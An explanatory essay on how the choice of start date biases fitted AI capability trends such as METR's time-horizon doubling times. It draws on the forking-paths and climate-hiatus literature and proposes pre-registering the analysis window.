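# Choosing the time window for an AI progress trend after a surprising model release

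## How AI progress trends are fitted and why the start date matters

Researchers who track AI progress usually plot a measure of each new model's ability against its release date and fit a straight line through the points. The slope of the line is the rate of progress, and it depends on the measure, the models included, and how far back the fit goes. METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, published a clear example in January 2026 in Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its estimates. The table gives the doubling time, which is the number of days it takes for the length of task that leading models can handle to double. Brackets show confidence intervals where METR gave them.

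| Models in the fit | Original task suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All, from 2019 on | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days |
| From 2023 on | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 on | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

The rate in the right-hand column more than doubles from top to bottom, although only the start date of the fit differs between rows. The top figure combines old and new estimates, because METR did not re-measure models from before 2023 on its new tasks and kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. This probably helps explain why the whole-period rate hardly changed between task suites. The intervals reflect uncertainty from the sampling of tasks, but not uncertainty about when the fit should start.

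### What the charts measure

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, running from choices that take a person a few seconds (which of these files is a shell script?) to jobs of about 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, ran each model about eight times per task, and fitted a curve to the results:

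P(success) = σ( β × (log h − log t) )

Here σ is the logistic function (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1), t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. When AI agents can complete a task, they typically do so several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest on some attempts.

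The other common yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks at once. A single benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years: the top models get nearly everything right and the test stops telling them apart. Epoch's answer is to fit one equation to all the benchmarks together:

performance = σ( α × (C − D) )

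C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Models evaluated on several benchmarks link the easy ones to the hard ones, so one scale can cover both. A version with data up to September 2025 used 1,123 evaluations of 147 models across 39 benchmarks.

The ECI scale is abstract, with points that don't correspond to hours or any other natural quantity, so analysts fit the line directly to the scores, without logarithms, and quote the rate in points per year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, which is a rise of about 18 points a year. A claim that progress doubled on this index means that the slope doubled.

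The trend line is usually fitted to the frontier series, which includes only models that set a new record when released, so most models are left out. GPT-5 entered the ECI series with a score of 150, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the following month, was excluded because it scored 142.5. This rule keeps small, cheap models from lowering the line, but it leaves very few points. METR's January update had eleven record-setting models, and only some of those came out in 2024 or later. The series also depends on which models were measured. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record, and in May 2026 it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

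### From points to a doubling time

A quantity that doubles at regular intervals traces an ever steeper curve on an ordinary chart. Its base-2 logarithm goes up by exactly one with each doubling, so steady doubling becomes a straight line:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × (release date)

The slope b is the number of doublings per unit of time, so the doubling time is 1/b. Analysts usually find a and b by least squares, which picks the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the line and the points.

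Three models from METR's January estimates show how the start date affects the fitted trend. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 320 minutes in November 2025. The base-2 logarithms are 1.8, 5.9 and 8.3, so a rise of one unit is one doubling. A least-squares line through all three gives one doubling every 155 days. Without GPT-4, the line through the other two rises 2.4 units in 273 days, or one doubling every 113 days. Three points are too few to estimate a trend, but larger datasets behave the same way. The models near either end of the window affect the slope most, and moving the start date changes which models those are.

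Kwa and colleagues fitted their line to models from 2019 to early 2025 and got a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. In earlier exploratory work, they had got a doubling time of about six months using models from 2023 onwards, and about three months using models from 2024 alone. They concluded that no extrapolation from so little data would be robust, so they wrote 66 very short tasks that let them measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and extend the series back to 2019.

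Two analysts can report different doubling times for what they both call 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, posted on the forum LessWrong, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time on METR's tasks at around 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Kwa and colleagues had got 104 days from 2024 models. Because a calendar year has only a handful of records, the result probably depends heavily on which model sets the starting level.

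Errors in the human task times have a fairly small effect on the trend's slope. If every time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and on a log scale this shifts the whole line up without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertain human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed more, rising by 28 to 47% when failed human attempts were counted. The choice of start date has a much larger effect on the doubling time, changing it by a factor of 2.2 in METR's table.

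Errors that vary with task length, however, change the slope of the trend line. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on the chart. Frontier models crossed that easy range somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which matters for any claim about 2024.

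### What the choice does to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster in late 2025 wants to know when models will reach a horizon of one working month, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of roughly five hours, so the horizon would have to double about 5.06 times (log₂(167/5)).

| Rate used | Time needed | Arrival, counting from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days (all data) | 2.7 years | August 2028 |
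| 130.8 days (from 2023) | 1.8 years | September 2027 |
| 88.6 days (from 2024) | 1.2 years | February 2027 |

The first and last dates are a year and a half apart, and the gap widens by another 108 days with every further doubling.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had to make this choice in January 2026. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. It was unclear whether a faster recent rate had replaced that trend, so Cotra raised the median forecast slightly, to 24 hours. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and by March the forecast already looked much too conservative to Cotra. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because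 its suite had few tasks that long. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite. A trend fitted to a short window depends heavily on these latest and least certain estimates.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A quoted rate of progress means little without its start date. For example, a doubling time of 110 days would be slower than METR's January estimate for the trend since 2024 but faster than its January estimate for the trend since 2023, so a reader who sees only the number cannot tell whether progress has slowed or sped up.

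### Windows, breakpoints and hinges

An analyst fits a trend to models released within a chosen range of dates, called the window. The first date in the window is the start date, and models released before it don't affect the fit.

A breakpoint is a date at which the trend is said to change. In a slope change, the line bends at that date and continues at the new angle, while in a level shift it jumps up and continues at the old angle. The two can look much alike shortly after a striking release, but they imply very different futures. If the 196-day trend makes a single jump worth one doubling, the working month and every later milestone arrive 196 days sooner. If the doubling time instead falls permanently from 196 days to 89, the working month arrives about 546 days sooner, and the gain is larger for later milestones.

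The usual way to write down a slope change is the hinge model, two straight lines that meet at the breakpoint:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here t is the release date and τ is the breakpoint. The slope is b before τ, where the last term is zero, and b + c after it, so the doubling time changes from 1/b to 1/(b + c). Progress sped up if c is above zero. A level shift needs a different extra term, a constant added from τ onward.

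Refitting from a later start date is a cruder method than fitting a hinge. A hinge fit keeps the older AI models in the data and makes the new trend line start where the old one ends. A later start date drops the older models and lets the line start at whatever height best fits the remaining points. It also leaves no earlier rate to compare against, so a doubling time "since 2024" cannot by itself show that anything changed in 2024.

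### When a later start is right

Old data may no longer describe the present. GPT-2 could not run in METR's agent set-up, so Kwa and colleagues assigned it a zero on all the longer tasks, and no model from before 2023 managed a task longer than a minute. It is reasonable to doubt that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 helps predict the pace of coding agents in 2026. Training methods also change. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, because developers were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Such an argument could justify a new window before any results were in.

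Practical reasons can also justify a start date. METR compared its two task suites from 2023 onwards because that was the period when it had data from both. It gave no comparable reason for the 2024 row.

Starting the window later makes the fitted slope less precise, because it leaves fewer points spread over a shorter time. If releases come at an even pace, halving the window halves both the number of points and the time they span, which makes the slope's standard error about 2.8 times as large. An analyst may accept this to exclude older models that no longer fit the current trend.

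Choosing the start date by looking at the result is a problem, even if the resulting rate is the same. Suppose one analyst decides at the end of 2023, for stated reasons, to track the rate from January 2024 onwards, and computes 89 days two years later. Another sees Claude Opus 4.5 land above the long-run line, tries several start dates, and settles on January 2024 because the line then runs close to the new point. Both report 89 days from the same models and formula, but the second analyst has used the surprising release twice, first to choose the window and then to measure the rate inside it.

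## How a start date chosen after a release distorts the trend

The second analyst's 89 days is more likely to be too fast than too slow, even though the calculation is correct. In a short window, the newest model has a large effect on the slope, and the model that prompted the refit probably owed part of its result to luck. The analyst would also have picked a different start date if the results had been different, which ordinary error bars don't account for.

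### The newest model tilts a short line

Suppose a record-setting model comes out every two months and the true doubling time is six months. Every model sits exactly on the trend except the latest, whose time horizon is twice what the trend implies. A least-squares line through the last six models gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, while a line through the last twelve gives 5.4 months.

If the last model lies e doublings above the trend, the fitted slope rises by:

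e × (T − m) / Σ(t − m)²

Here T is the last model's release date, m is the average release date in the window, and the sum runs over the release dates t of all the models in the window. If six models are released two months apart, in months 0 to 10, their average date is 5 and the squared distances from it add up to 70. The slope therefore rises by 5/70, or 0.071 doublings a month, from 0.167 to 0.238, which shortens the doubling time from 6 months to 4.2. With twelve models at the same spacing, the last one is 11 months from the average date, but the squared distances add up to 572, so the slope rises by only 0.019.

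Statisticians call this effect leverage. For evenly spaced releases, the error shrinks roughly with the square of the number of models:

| Models in the window | Months from first to last | Fitted doubling time (true value: 6 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3.2 months |
| 6 | 10 | 4.2 months |
| 8 | 14 | 4.8 months |
| 12 | 22 | 5.4 months |
| 24 | 46 | 5.8 months |

An analyst who tries later and later start dates gets a faster rate each time, as if progress had been speeding up for years. In this example, a single model causes the whole pattern. A real acceleration would produce a similar pattern, so faster rates in shorter windows aren't enough to tell an acceleration from the effect of one model.

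The line fitted to the shorter window also seems to fit the newest model better. In the six-model window, the line tilts enough to close just over half the gap, leaving the model 0.48 doublings above it. In the twelve-model window, the model is still 0.71 doublings above the line. Someone who picks a start date by checking whether the line runs close to the new point will therefore tend to pick a late one.

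The first model in the window has as much leverage as the last. If the first is one doubling too low and all the others are on trend, the six-model fit again gives 4.2 months. If the first is too low and the last too high, the fit gives 3.2 months. A model near the middle has little effect. A one-doubling error in the third model would move the estimate only to 6.6 months, in the other direction. An analyst who can choose the start date may unintentionally start from an unusually weak model.

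Leverage alone doesn't make the usual error bars wrong. In the six-model example, the ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 8.1 months, which includes the true value. A reader who looked at the interval rather than the headline rate would correctly conclude that six models give little evidence about whether anything changed.

### A surprising result is partly luck

An analyst who refitted the trend to the last six models after every release, impressive or not, would overestimate the rate of progress about as often as they underestimated it. Refitting only after impressive releases biases the estimate upward.

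A model can land above the trend because developers have found a lasting improvement. It can also land there because the test suite happened to contain tasks that suited it, because it did well on a few borderline tasks, or because its developer released it a month earlier than usual. Luck of this kind mostly doesn't carry over to the next model, which therefore tends to land closer to the old line. This is regression to the mean. In the simplest case, where the lasting part and the luck are independent and normally distributed:

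expected lasting part = observed surprise × V / (V + L)

A model's distance from the trend is partly lasting and partly luck. If the two parts have equal variance across releases, an analyst who sees a model land one doubling above the trend should expect half a doubling to persist. The variance from luck may be large for the longest horizons, since METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned more than three and a half doublings. Some measurement error persists, however, because METR runs successive models on the same tasks, and a suite that overstates one model's horizon may overstate its successor's too.

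Consider an example with the same six-month doubling time and two-month gap between releases, but with random scatter that has a standard deviation of half a doubling. The analyst refits the trend to the last six models whenever a new one lands more than one standard deviation above the true line. About 16% of releases do so by chance, so the analyst refits at least once in roughly 65% of years even when the trend is perfectly steady. The models that prompt a refit are on average 0.76 doublings above the true line, and a typical refit gives a doubling time of about 4.5 months instead of six.

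Psychologists have had the same problem with experiments. Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl found a large, statistically significant link between political extremism and seeing shades of gray as closer to black or white. Before publishing, they repeated the study on a large new sample, with the analysis fixed in advance. According to American Scientist's *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), their first estimate implied a 99% chance that the repeat would reach significance, but it found no significant link (p = 0.59). The 99% was far too high because it was calculated as if the first estimate were accurate.

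### One analysis can still be biased

Running twenty tests and reporting the best one is misleading. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains why a result can be misleading in the same way even if the analyst ran only one test.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. To calculate it, a statistician has to consider what the researcher would have done with data that nobody has seen. Gelman and Loken write a test fixed in advance as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is the choices in the analysis, such as which observations to exclude. But often a researcher looks at the data, settles on one sensible analysis and runs only that. Gelman and Loken write this as T(y; φ(y)), because the choices now depend on the data. The researcher never searches for a good result, but other data would have led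 to a different test, and the published p-value doesn't account for this.

Suppose an analyst looks at a chart and tests for a breakpoint in either early 2023 or early 2024, whichever date shows the sharper bend. On a steady trend, a test at either date has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The analyst runs only one test, but because they chose the sharper bend, it gives a false alarm whenever either test would have. If the two tests are independent, this happens 9.75% of the time, almost twice the stated rate.

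Gelman and Loken point out that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, even when researchers had the hypothesis before they saw the data, as they often say they did. In American Scientist, Gelman and Loken compare two psychology papers published in the same journal in 2013, both about how the menstrual cycle affects women's behavior. One group reported an effect on wearing red or pink, and the other reported an effect on voting intentions that differed between single and married women. The groups compared different days of the cycle and used different rules for excluding data, and each found a statistically significant result with its own choices. The claim that "AI progress has sped up recently" is at least as flexible, since a bend in the trend in 2023, early 2024 or late 2025 would fit it.

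Disclosing every analysis does not solve the problem either. In 2016 the American Statistical Association warned that nobody can draw valid conclusions from p-values without knowing how many analyses the researchers ran. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agreed but added that readers also need to know what the researchers would have done with different data. Many Bayesian statisticians object that an analyst's unused plans should not affect what we conclude from the data, but anyone who quotes a p-value or a conventional confidence interval has already accepted that those plans matter.

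### How quickly small choices add up

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used simulation to measure the effect of flexible analysis. They generated 15,000 random samples with no real effect, analyzed each in several ordinary ways, and counted how often at least one analysis was significant at the 5% level. The basic design compared two groups of 20 people.

| Freedom allowed to the researcher | False-positive rate |
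|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Adding 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Controlling for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Running three conditions and reporting any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| The first two freedoms together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

Most researchers wouldn't consider any of the four cheating. To show what the four make possible, Simmons and colleagues ran a real experiment with 20 students and reported that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made people nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.04.

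"False-Positive Psychology" simulated a researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests again after adding one person to each, and stops when the result is significant or each group has 50 people. When there is no real effect, this researcher still finds one 22% of the time. People who look for an acceleration in AI progress after every release do something similar, but with no set point at which they stop looking.

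An analyst fitting an AI progress trend can start in 2019, 2023 or 2024. There are five measures to choose from, the ECI and four versions of METR's time horizon (at 50% or 80% success, on the original task suite or Time Horizon 1.1). The fit can include only record-setting models or every major developer's best model. Together, these choices allow 30 different analyses, and a careful person could defend any of them.

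The 30 analyses are far from independent, because they use many of the same models. If they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 79%. The chance is 40% if they behave like ten independent tests and 23% if they behave like five. It is hard to say which is closer, but even 23% is more than four times the nominal 5%. A claim about one developer adds another choice, since the analyst could have picked whichever company had just done well.

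Gelman and Loken note that flexible analysis does little harm when the real differences are large, the samples are big and the measurements are precise. Forking paths are therefore not a concern for the claim that AI time horizons have grown, because the growth is enormous and appears under every choice of analysis. A change in the rate of growth is a much smaller effect, and the evidence for it comes from a handful of recent models.

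### Disappointing releases produce the opposite error

By the same arithmetic, a model below the trend line lengthens the estimated doubling time. In the worked case above, a model 0.76 doublings below the line would raise the estimate from six months to about 8.9 months if it stayed in the fit. Often it would be left out, because the frontier series includes only models that beat their predecessors. A trend that doubles every six months gains only a third of a doubling between releases two months apart, so a model more than a third of a doubling below the line will usually fail to set a record. A disappointing release is therefore more likely to show up as a long gap between records, or in press commentary, than as a low point on the chart.

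OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 led to a wave of such commentary. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, New Scientist ran the headline "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down," and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall." The introduction to The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025) presented GPT-5 as the latest sign that progress on large language models had stalled. Futurism's *Long Way to The Top* claimed that new models' benchmark gains appeared to be slowing down.

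These judgments depended heavily on which earlier model people compared GPT-5 with. Zvi, in *GPT-5*, replied that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was large, but the advance looked small because OpenAI's o1 and o3 had already delivered much of the improvement. OpenAI had released o3 only four months before GPT-5, while GPT-4 was more than two years old. Choosing which model to compare with also sets the start date of the trend, and a four-month window is almost useless for estimating a rate of progress.

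GPT-5 set a new record on the ECI. After its release, some people reported a stall, while ryan_greenblatt estimated in a post about its implications that progress on METR's tasks was faster in 2025 than in earlier years. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a time horizon about twice as long as GPT-5's, so progress had not stalled.

### The warming "pause" that began in a hot year

Climate scientists have argued about start dates twice, with much more data. From about 2009, many papers discussed a "pause" or "hiatus" in global warming, usually dated from 1998 or 2001, both unusually warm years. A trend line that starts in a warm year starts too high, which makes the later warming look slower. Starting an AI trend from a weak model distorts it in the other direction, making progress look faster.

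Risbey, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2018), in *A fluctuation in surface temperature in historical context*, found 90 papers on the global warming "pause" that gave enough detail to reproduce the period and data used. The start dates ranged from 1995 to 2004 and usually had little or no statistical justification. None of the papers that claimed to find a significant slowdown corrected for having selected the period because its trend was low.

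Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, measured how much this correction matters. In the British HadCRUT4 temperature record, the warming rate fell from 0.17°C per decade in 1972–2000 to 0.03°C per decade in 2001–2014. Under steady warming, a 14-year period chosen at random would have had a less than 2% chance of showing a trend that low. But people had picked this period because its trend was low. Rahmstorf and colleagues therefore simulated 10,000 temperature histories with steady warming and ordinary year-to-year noise, and 31% of them contained at least one 14-year stretch with a trend as low as the observed one. In NASA's record, which covers the fast-warming Arctic better, the correction raised the chance from below 10% to 73%.

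They compare the mistake to testing whether two dice are loaded. A pair of ones on the first roll is mildly suspicious, but a pair of ones somewhere in a long series of rolls is no evidence that they are loaded. Their corrected figures are probably still too low, because they took the 14-year length as given, and people had also chosen that length after seeing the data.

Much of the apparent pause also came from letting the new trend line start above the end of the earlier one, an upward jump that nobody had mentioned. Risbey and colleagues calculated the trend from 1998 using the temperature data available at each point in time. In the older HadCRUT3 data, a line fitted separately from the earlier trend was nearly flat for end dates between 2008 and 2012. When they required the line to join the earlier trend, as a hinge model does, the warming rate never fell below 0.1°C per decade in any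 dataset.

A test that finds no change is informative only if it could have found one. In *Change points of global temperature*, Cahill, Rahmstorf and Parnell (2015) let the data determine the breakpoints in four temperature records and found none after about 1970. When they tested their method on 100 artificial records in which warming stopped in 1998, it detected the change in 92. Their failure to find a later breakpoint in the real records is therefore strong evidence that warming had not stopped, but weaker evidence against a modest slowdown, which would have been harder to detect.

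### The "surge" after 2023

After record heat in 2023, the debate reversed, and some scientists argued that warming had sped up. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, tested this claim with methods that accounted for the search over possible dates for a change in trend. They found no change after the 1970s in any of four temperature records.

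In the HadCRUT record since 1970, the most striking break came in 2012, when the warming rate rose 53%, from 0.019 to 0.029°C a year. After allowing for year-to-year noise and the search over possible break dates, Beaulieu and colleagues calculated that the later rate would have needed to be at least 0.039°C a year, more than double the earlier one, to count as significant. Yet 2023 was an outlier in all four records, above the 99th percentile of what the old trend predicted. A very surprising observation, whether a year's temperature or an AI model, is not necessarily good evidence that the trend has changed.

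Beaulieu and colleagues also tested for a change in either direction. Testing only for an increase would have made one easier to detect, but they considered this unjustified because the idea of an increase had come from the same observations and because people had recently been debating a pause.

Critics pointed out that the test was weak. According to Skeptical Science's *The great acceleration debate*, it could have detected a change after 2010 only if the rate had risen by about 85%, well above what climate scientists expected. Beaulieu and colleagues had acknowledged that a real change might be too small or too recent to detect, and estimated that an increase of about 35% starting around 2010 would become detectable only around 2035.

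Two of the scientists who had rejected the pause, Foster and Rahmstorf, found an acceleration sooner than that, in their 2026 paper *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*. They estimated how much El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun had affected temperatures, and subtracted those effects. With less noise in the data, a hinge model showed a change in 2013 or 2014 with over 99% confidence in all five datasets, after allowing for the search over dates. Without the adjustment, the same test still fell short of 95%. When they left out 2023 and 2024, only two of the five adjusted datasets reached 95%.

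The result is good evidence but not conclusive. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, called the methods generally sound but noted that the tests ignore uncertainty in the temperature adjustment. Robert Lund, a co-author of the 2024 paper, remained less sure that warming had accelerated, according to Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*. The size of the change is also unsettled. Foster and Rahmstorf used a hinge model to estimate recent warming at 0.34 to 0.42°C per decade, while two other estimates reported in Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says* were both 0.27°C.

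In 2017, Rahmstorf and colleagues wrote that three record-hot years in a row did not show an acceleration, but that later data might reveal one starting around 2014. If the 2026 result is right, that is roughly what happened, and it took more than a decade to establish. Correcting for a chosen start date prevents many false alarms, but it also delays the detection of real changes. Climate scientists had more than 50 annual temperatures since 1970 and independent measurements of El Niño to help remove noise. An AI analyst has only eleven record-setting models and no separate measure of how much luck contributed to each record.

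## Fixing the window before the next release

An analyst who chooses the start date before a surprising release can't choose it to fit the surprise. Researchers call this pre-registration, which means publishing a dated plan for analyzing data before seeing the data. For an AI trend, the plan can fit on one page, but it has to include answers to eight questions. If it leaves a question open, the analyst can choose the answer after seeing the result.

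1. Which metric, and which version of it?
2. Which models count?
3. What rule sets the start date?
4. What curve will the analyst fit?
5. How far ahead must the curve forecast?
6. How large a miss counts as a change in the trend?
7. What happens if the task suite changes?
8. On which dates will the analyst refit?

### The metric and the models

"METR's time horizon" is too vague a description of the measure, because the estimates depend on the task set and how the curve is fitted. In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) then tested other choices that seemed just as reasonable. Excluding publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed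 by only 5 to 10%. Using other success curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

Nearly all these variations stay inside METR's very wide confidence intervals. But they change the result most for the newest model, which is closest to the upper limit of the task suite and also has the most leverage on the trend. In the earlier example of six models released two months apart, cutting only the last model's time horizon by 40% would lengthen the estimated doubling time from 6 months to 8.8. A registration should therefore name the task suite and the success rate, and link to a fixed copy of METR's published scoring code.

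Forecasts of rates are safer to register than forecasts of levels, because errors in the human task times have little effect on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forecast of a level, such as Cotra's median of 24 hours by the end of 2026, can therefore turn out right or wrong because of how METR timed the tasks.

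The rule for which models count matters too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) repeated its analysis under four rules. One kept only record-setting models, and another kept every main numbered release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily values, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. The broad conclusions held under all four, but results from a shorter window may depend more on the rule. Anyone trying to detect a slowdown has good reason to prefer the numbered releases, because a series of records leaves out most disappointing models.

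A model may be measured months after its release. Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and METR added its time horizon on 3 February 2026. Someone who registered a plan in January would not have known the time horizon but could have read a lot about how good the model was, so only models released after the registration should count as unseen.

### Five rules for the start date

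Most start-date rules need only a calendar or a count. Applied to METR's January 2026 estimates, they give these doubling times:

| Start-date rule | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All data, from 2019 | 196.5 days |
| Fixed date, 1 January 2023 | 130.8 days |
| Last 24 months | 88.6 days |
| Last 12 months, or last four records | 120 days |
| Last three records | 158 days |

The last four records are Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Dropping the first lowers the estimated rate of progress by almost a quarter, so a later start doesn't always make progress look faster. Registering "the last few records" without a number does little to fix the window, because the analyst can still choose the number after the next release.

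Using all the data removes the choice of start date and gives the smallest random error, but it assumes that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is informative about current progress. How far back the data go also depends on the metric. METR's series begins in 2019, while Epoch AI's analysis of the Epoch Capabilities Index begins with GPT-3.5 in March 2022.

A fixed start date is the easiest rule for an outsider to check. The window grows with every release, so the estimate becomes more precise but slower to respond to a change. The reason for choosing the date needs to be unrelated to the shape of the trend. For Time Horizon 1.1, 1 January 2023 meets this requirement because METR did not re-measure any older model on that suite.

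A window of the last *k* records has a fixed number of points, but its length depends on how often records are set. Six records two months apart span ten months. If records start to arrive monthly, six of them span five months and the slope's standard error doubles. The window therefore shrinks when progress is fast, which is when people most want a reliable estimate.

A window of the last *k* months has a constant length, so analysts can compare one period with the next. However, it may contain very few records, and the estimate can change when an old model drops out. Suppose a weak model at the start of the window has shortened the estimated doubling time from six months to 4.2. When that model leaves the window, the estimate returns to about six months, and progress appears to have slowed even though no new model was worse than expected.

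The fifth rule starts the window at an outside event, such as the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This is the only rule that comes with an explanation of why the rate should change. But AI has many notable events each year, so an analyst who has seen a bend in the trend can usually find an event near it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put the acceleration in April 2024 on its own index and in October 2024 on METR's time horizons, and linked both to the rise of reasoning models. Since the same explanation fits dates six months apart, it does little to fix a start date. The analyst would have to name the event and its exact date before its effect shows up in the scores.

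### Stale data against too few data

Including old models biases the estimate if the rate of progress has changed since their release, but dropping them makes the estimate noisier. A small example shows how the two errors trade off.

Suppose a new model sets a record every two months, and the records scatter randomly around the trend by half a doubling. The trend rose by 1.5 doublings a year until the twelfth most recent record and has risen by 2 a year since. An analyst wants to estimate the current rate. The estimate's total error is the square root of the sum of its squared bias and squared random error, and all errors are in doublings a year.

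| Records in the window | From before the change | Bias | Random error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 4 | −0.10 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 24 | 12 | −0.27 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 36 | 24 | −0.38 | 0.05 | 0.38 |

The best window in the table includes four outdated records. Even someone who knew exactly when the rate changed would get a better estimate by starting the window slightly before the change. The six-record window contains only current data, but its error is larger than the difference between the old and new rates.

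A bigger change would favor shorter windows. If the rate had risen from one doubling a year to two, the 36-record window would have an error of 0.76, slightly worse than the six-record window. The analyst doesn't know the size or date of the change in advance, so the choice of window depends on which changes seem plausible. With only a few noisy records a year, a window of less than about two years is hard to defend unless the analyst expects a very large change.

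### The curve, the forecast distance and the threshold

For a series this short, a straight line through the base-2 logarithms is the natural first choice, because a more flexible curve can bend towards the last model or two. An analyst who wants to compare several curves should list them all in the registration and state the rule for choosing among them.

One fair way to choose a time window is to test how well each window's curve predicts models it was not fitted to, which requires deciding how far ahead to forecast. Epoch AI chose six months. A shorter forecast can be checked sooner, but over a few months fast and slow trends predict nearly the same results.

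The threshold is how far from the trend line new models must lie before the analyst reports a change. For example, an analyst fits a line to 18 records two months apart, with the same scatter as before, and finds a doubling time of six months. The analyst keeps this line fixed and will report a change if later records lie, on average, more than one doubling above or below it.

| Records tested | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a doubled rate |
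|---|---|---|
| Next 6 months (3 records) | 1% | 20% |
| Next 12 months (6 records) | 0.6% | 68% |

A one-year wait more than triples the chance of detecting a doubled rate. Even then, a rise of one third would trigger the alarm only about 5% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more real changes but also raise more false alarms. The analyst has to decide whether a missed change or a false alarm is worse, and should write down that decision before the next release, while it doesn't yet favor anyone.

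### Revised task suites and refit dates

When METR replaced its task suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two fits covered mostly the same models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR considered the new suite better overall, but thought its tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty because it had no rigid criteria for selecting them.

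An analyst without a rule for revisions could keep whichever suite gives the answer they prefer. Mixing suites in one series is worse. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on the old suite and 214 on the new one, so a series that switched suites just before GPT-5 would include a gain of 0.63 doublings that had nothing to do with progress. The safest rule is to refit the whole window on the new suite and publish the old result beside it. This requires new estimates for enough of the old models, and METR re-estimated only 14 of 33.

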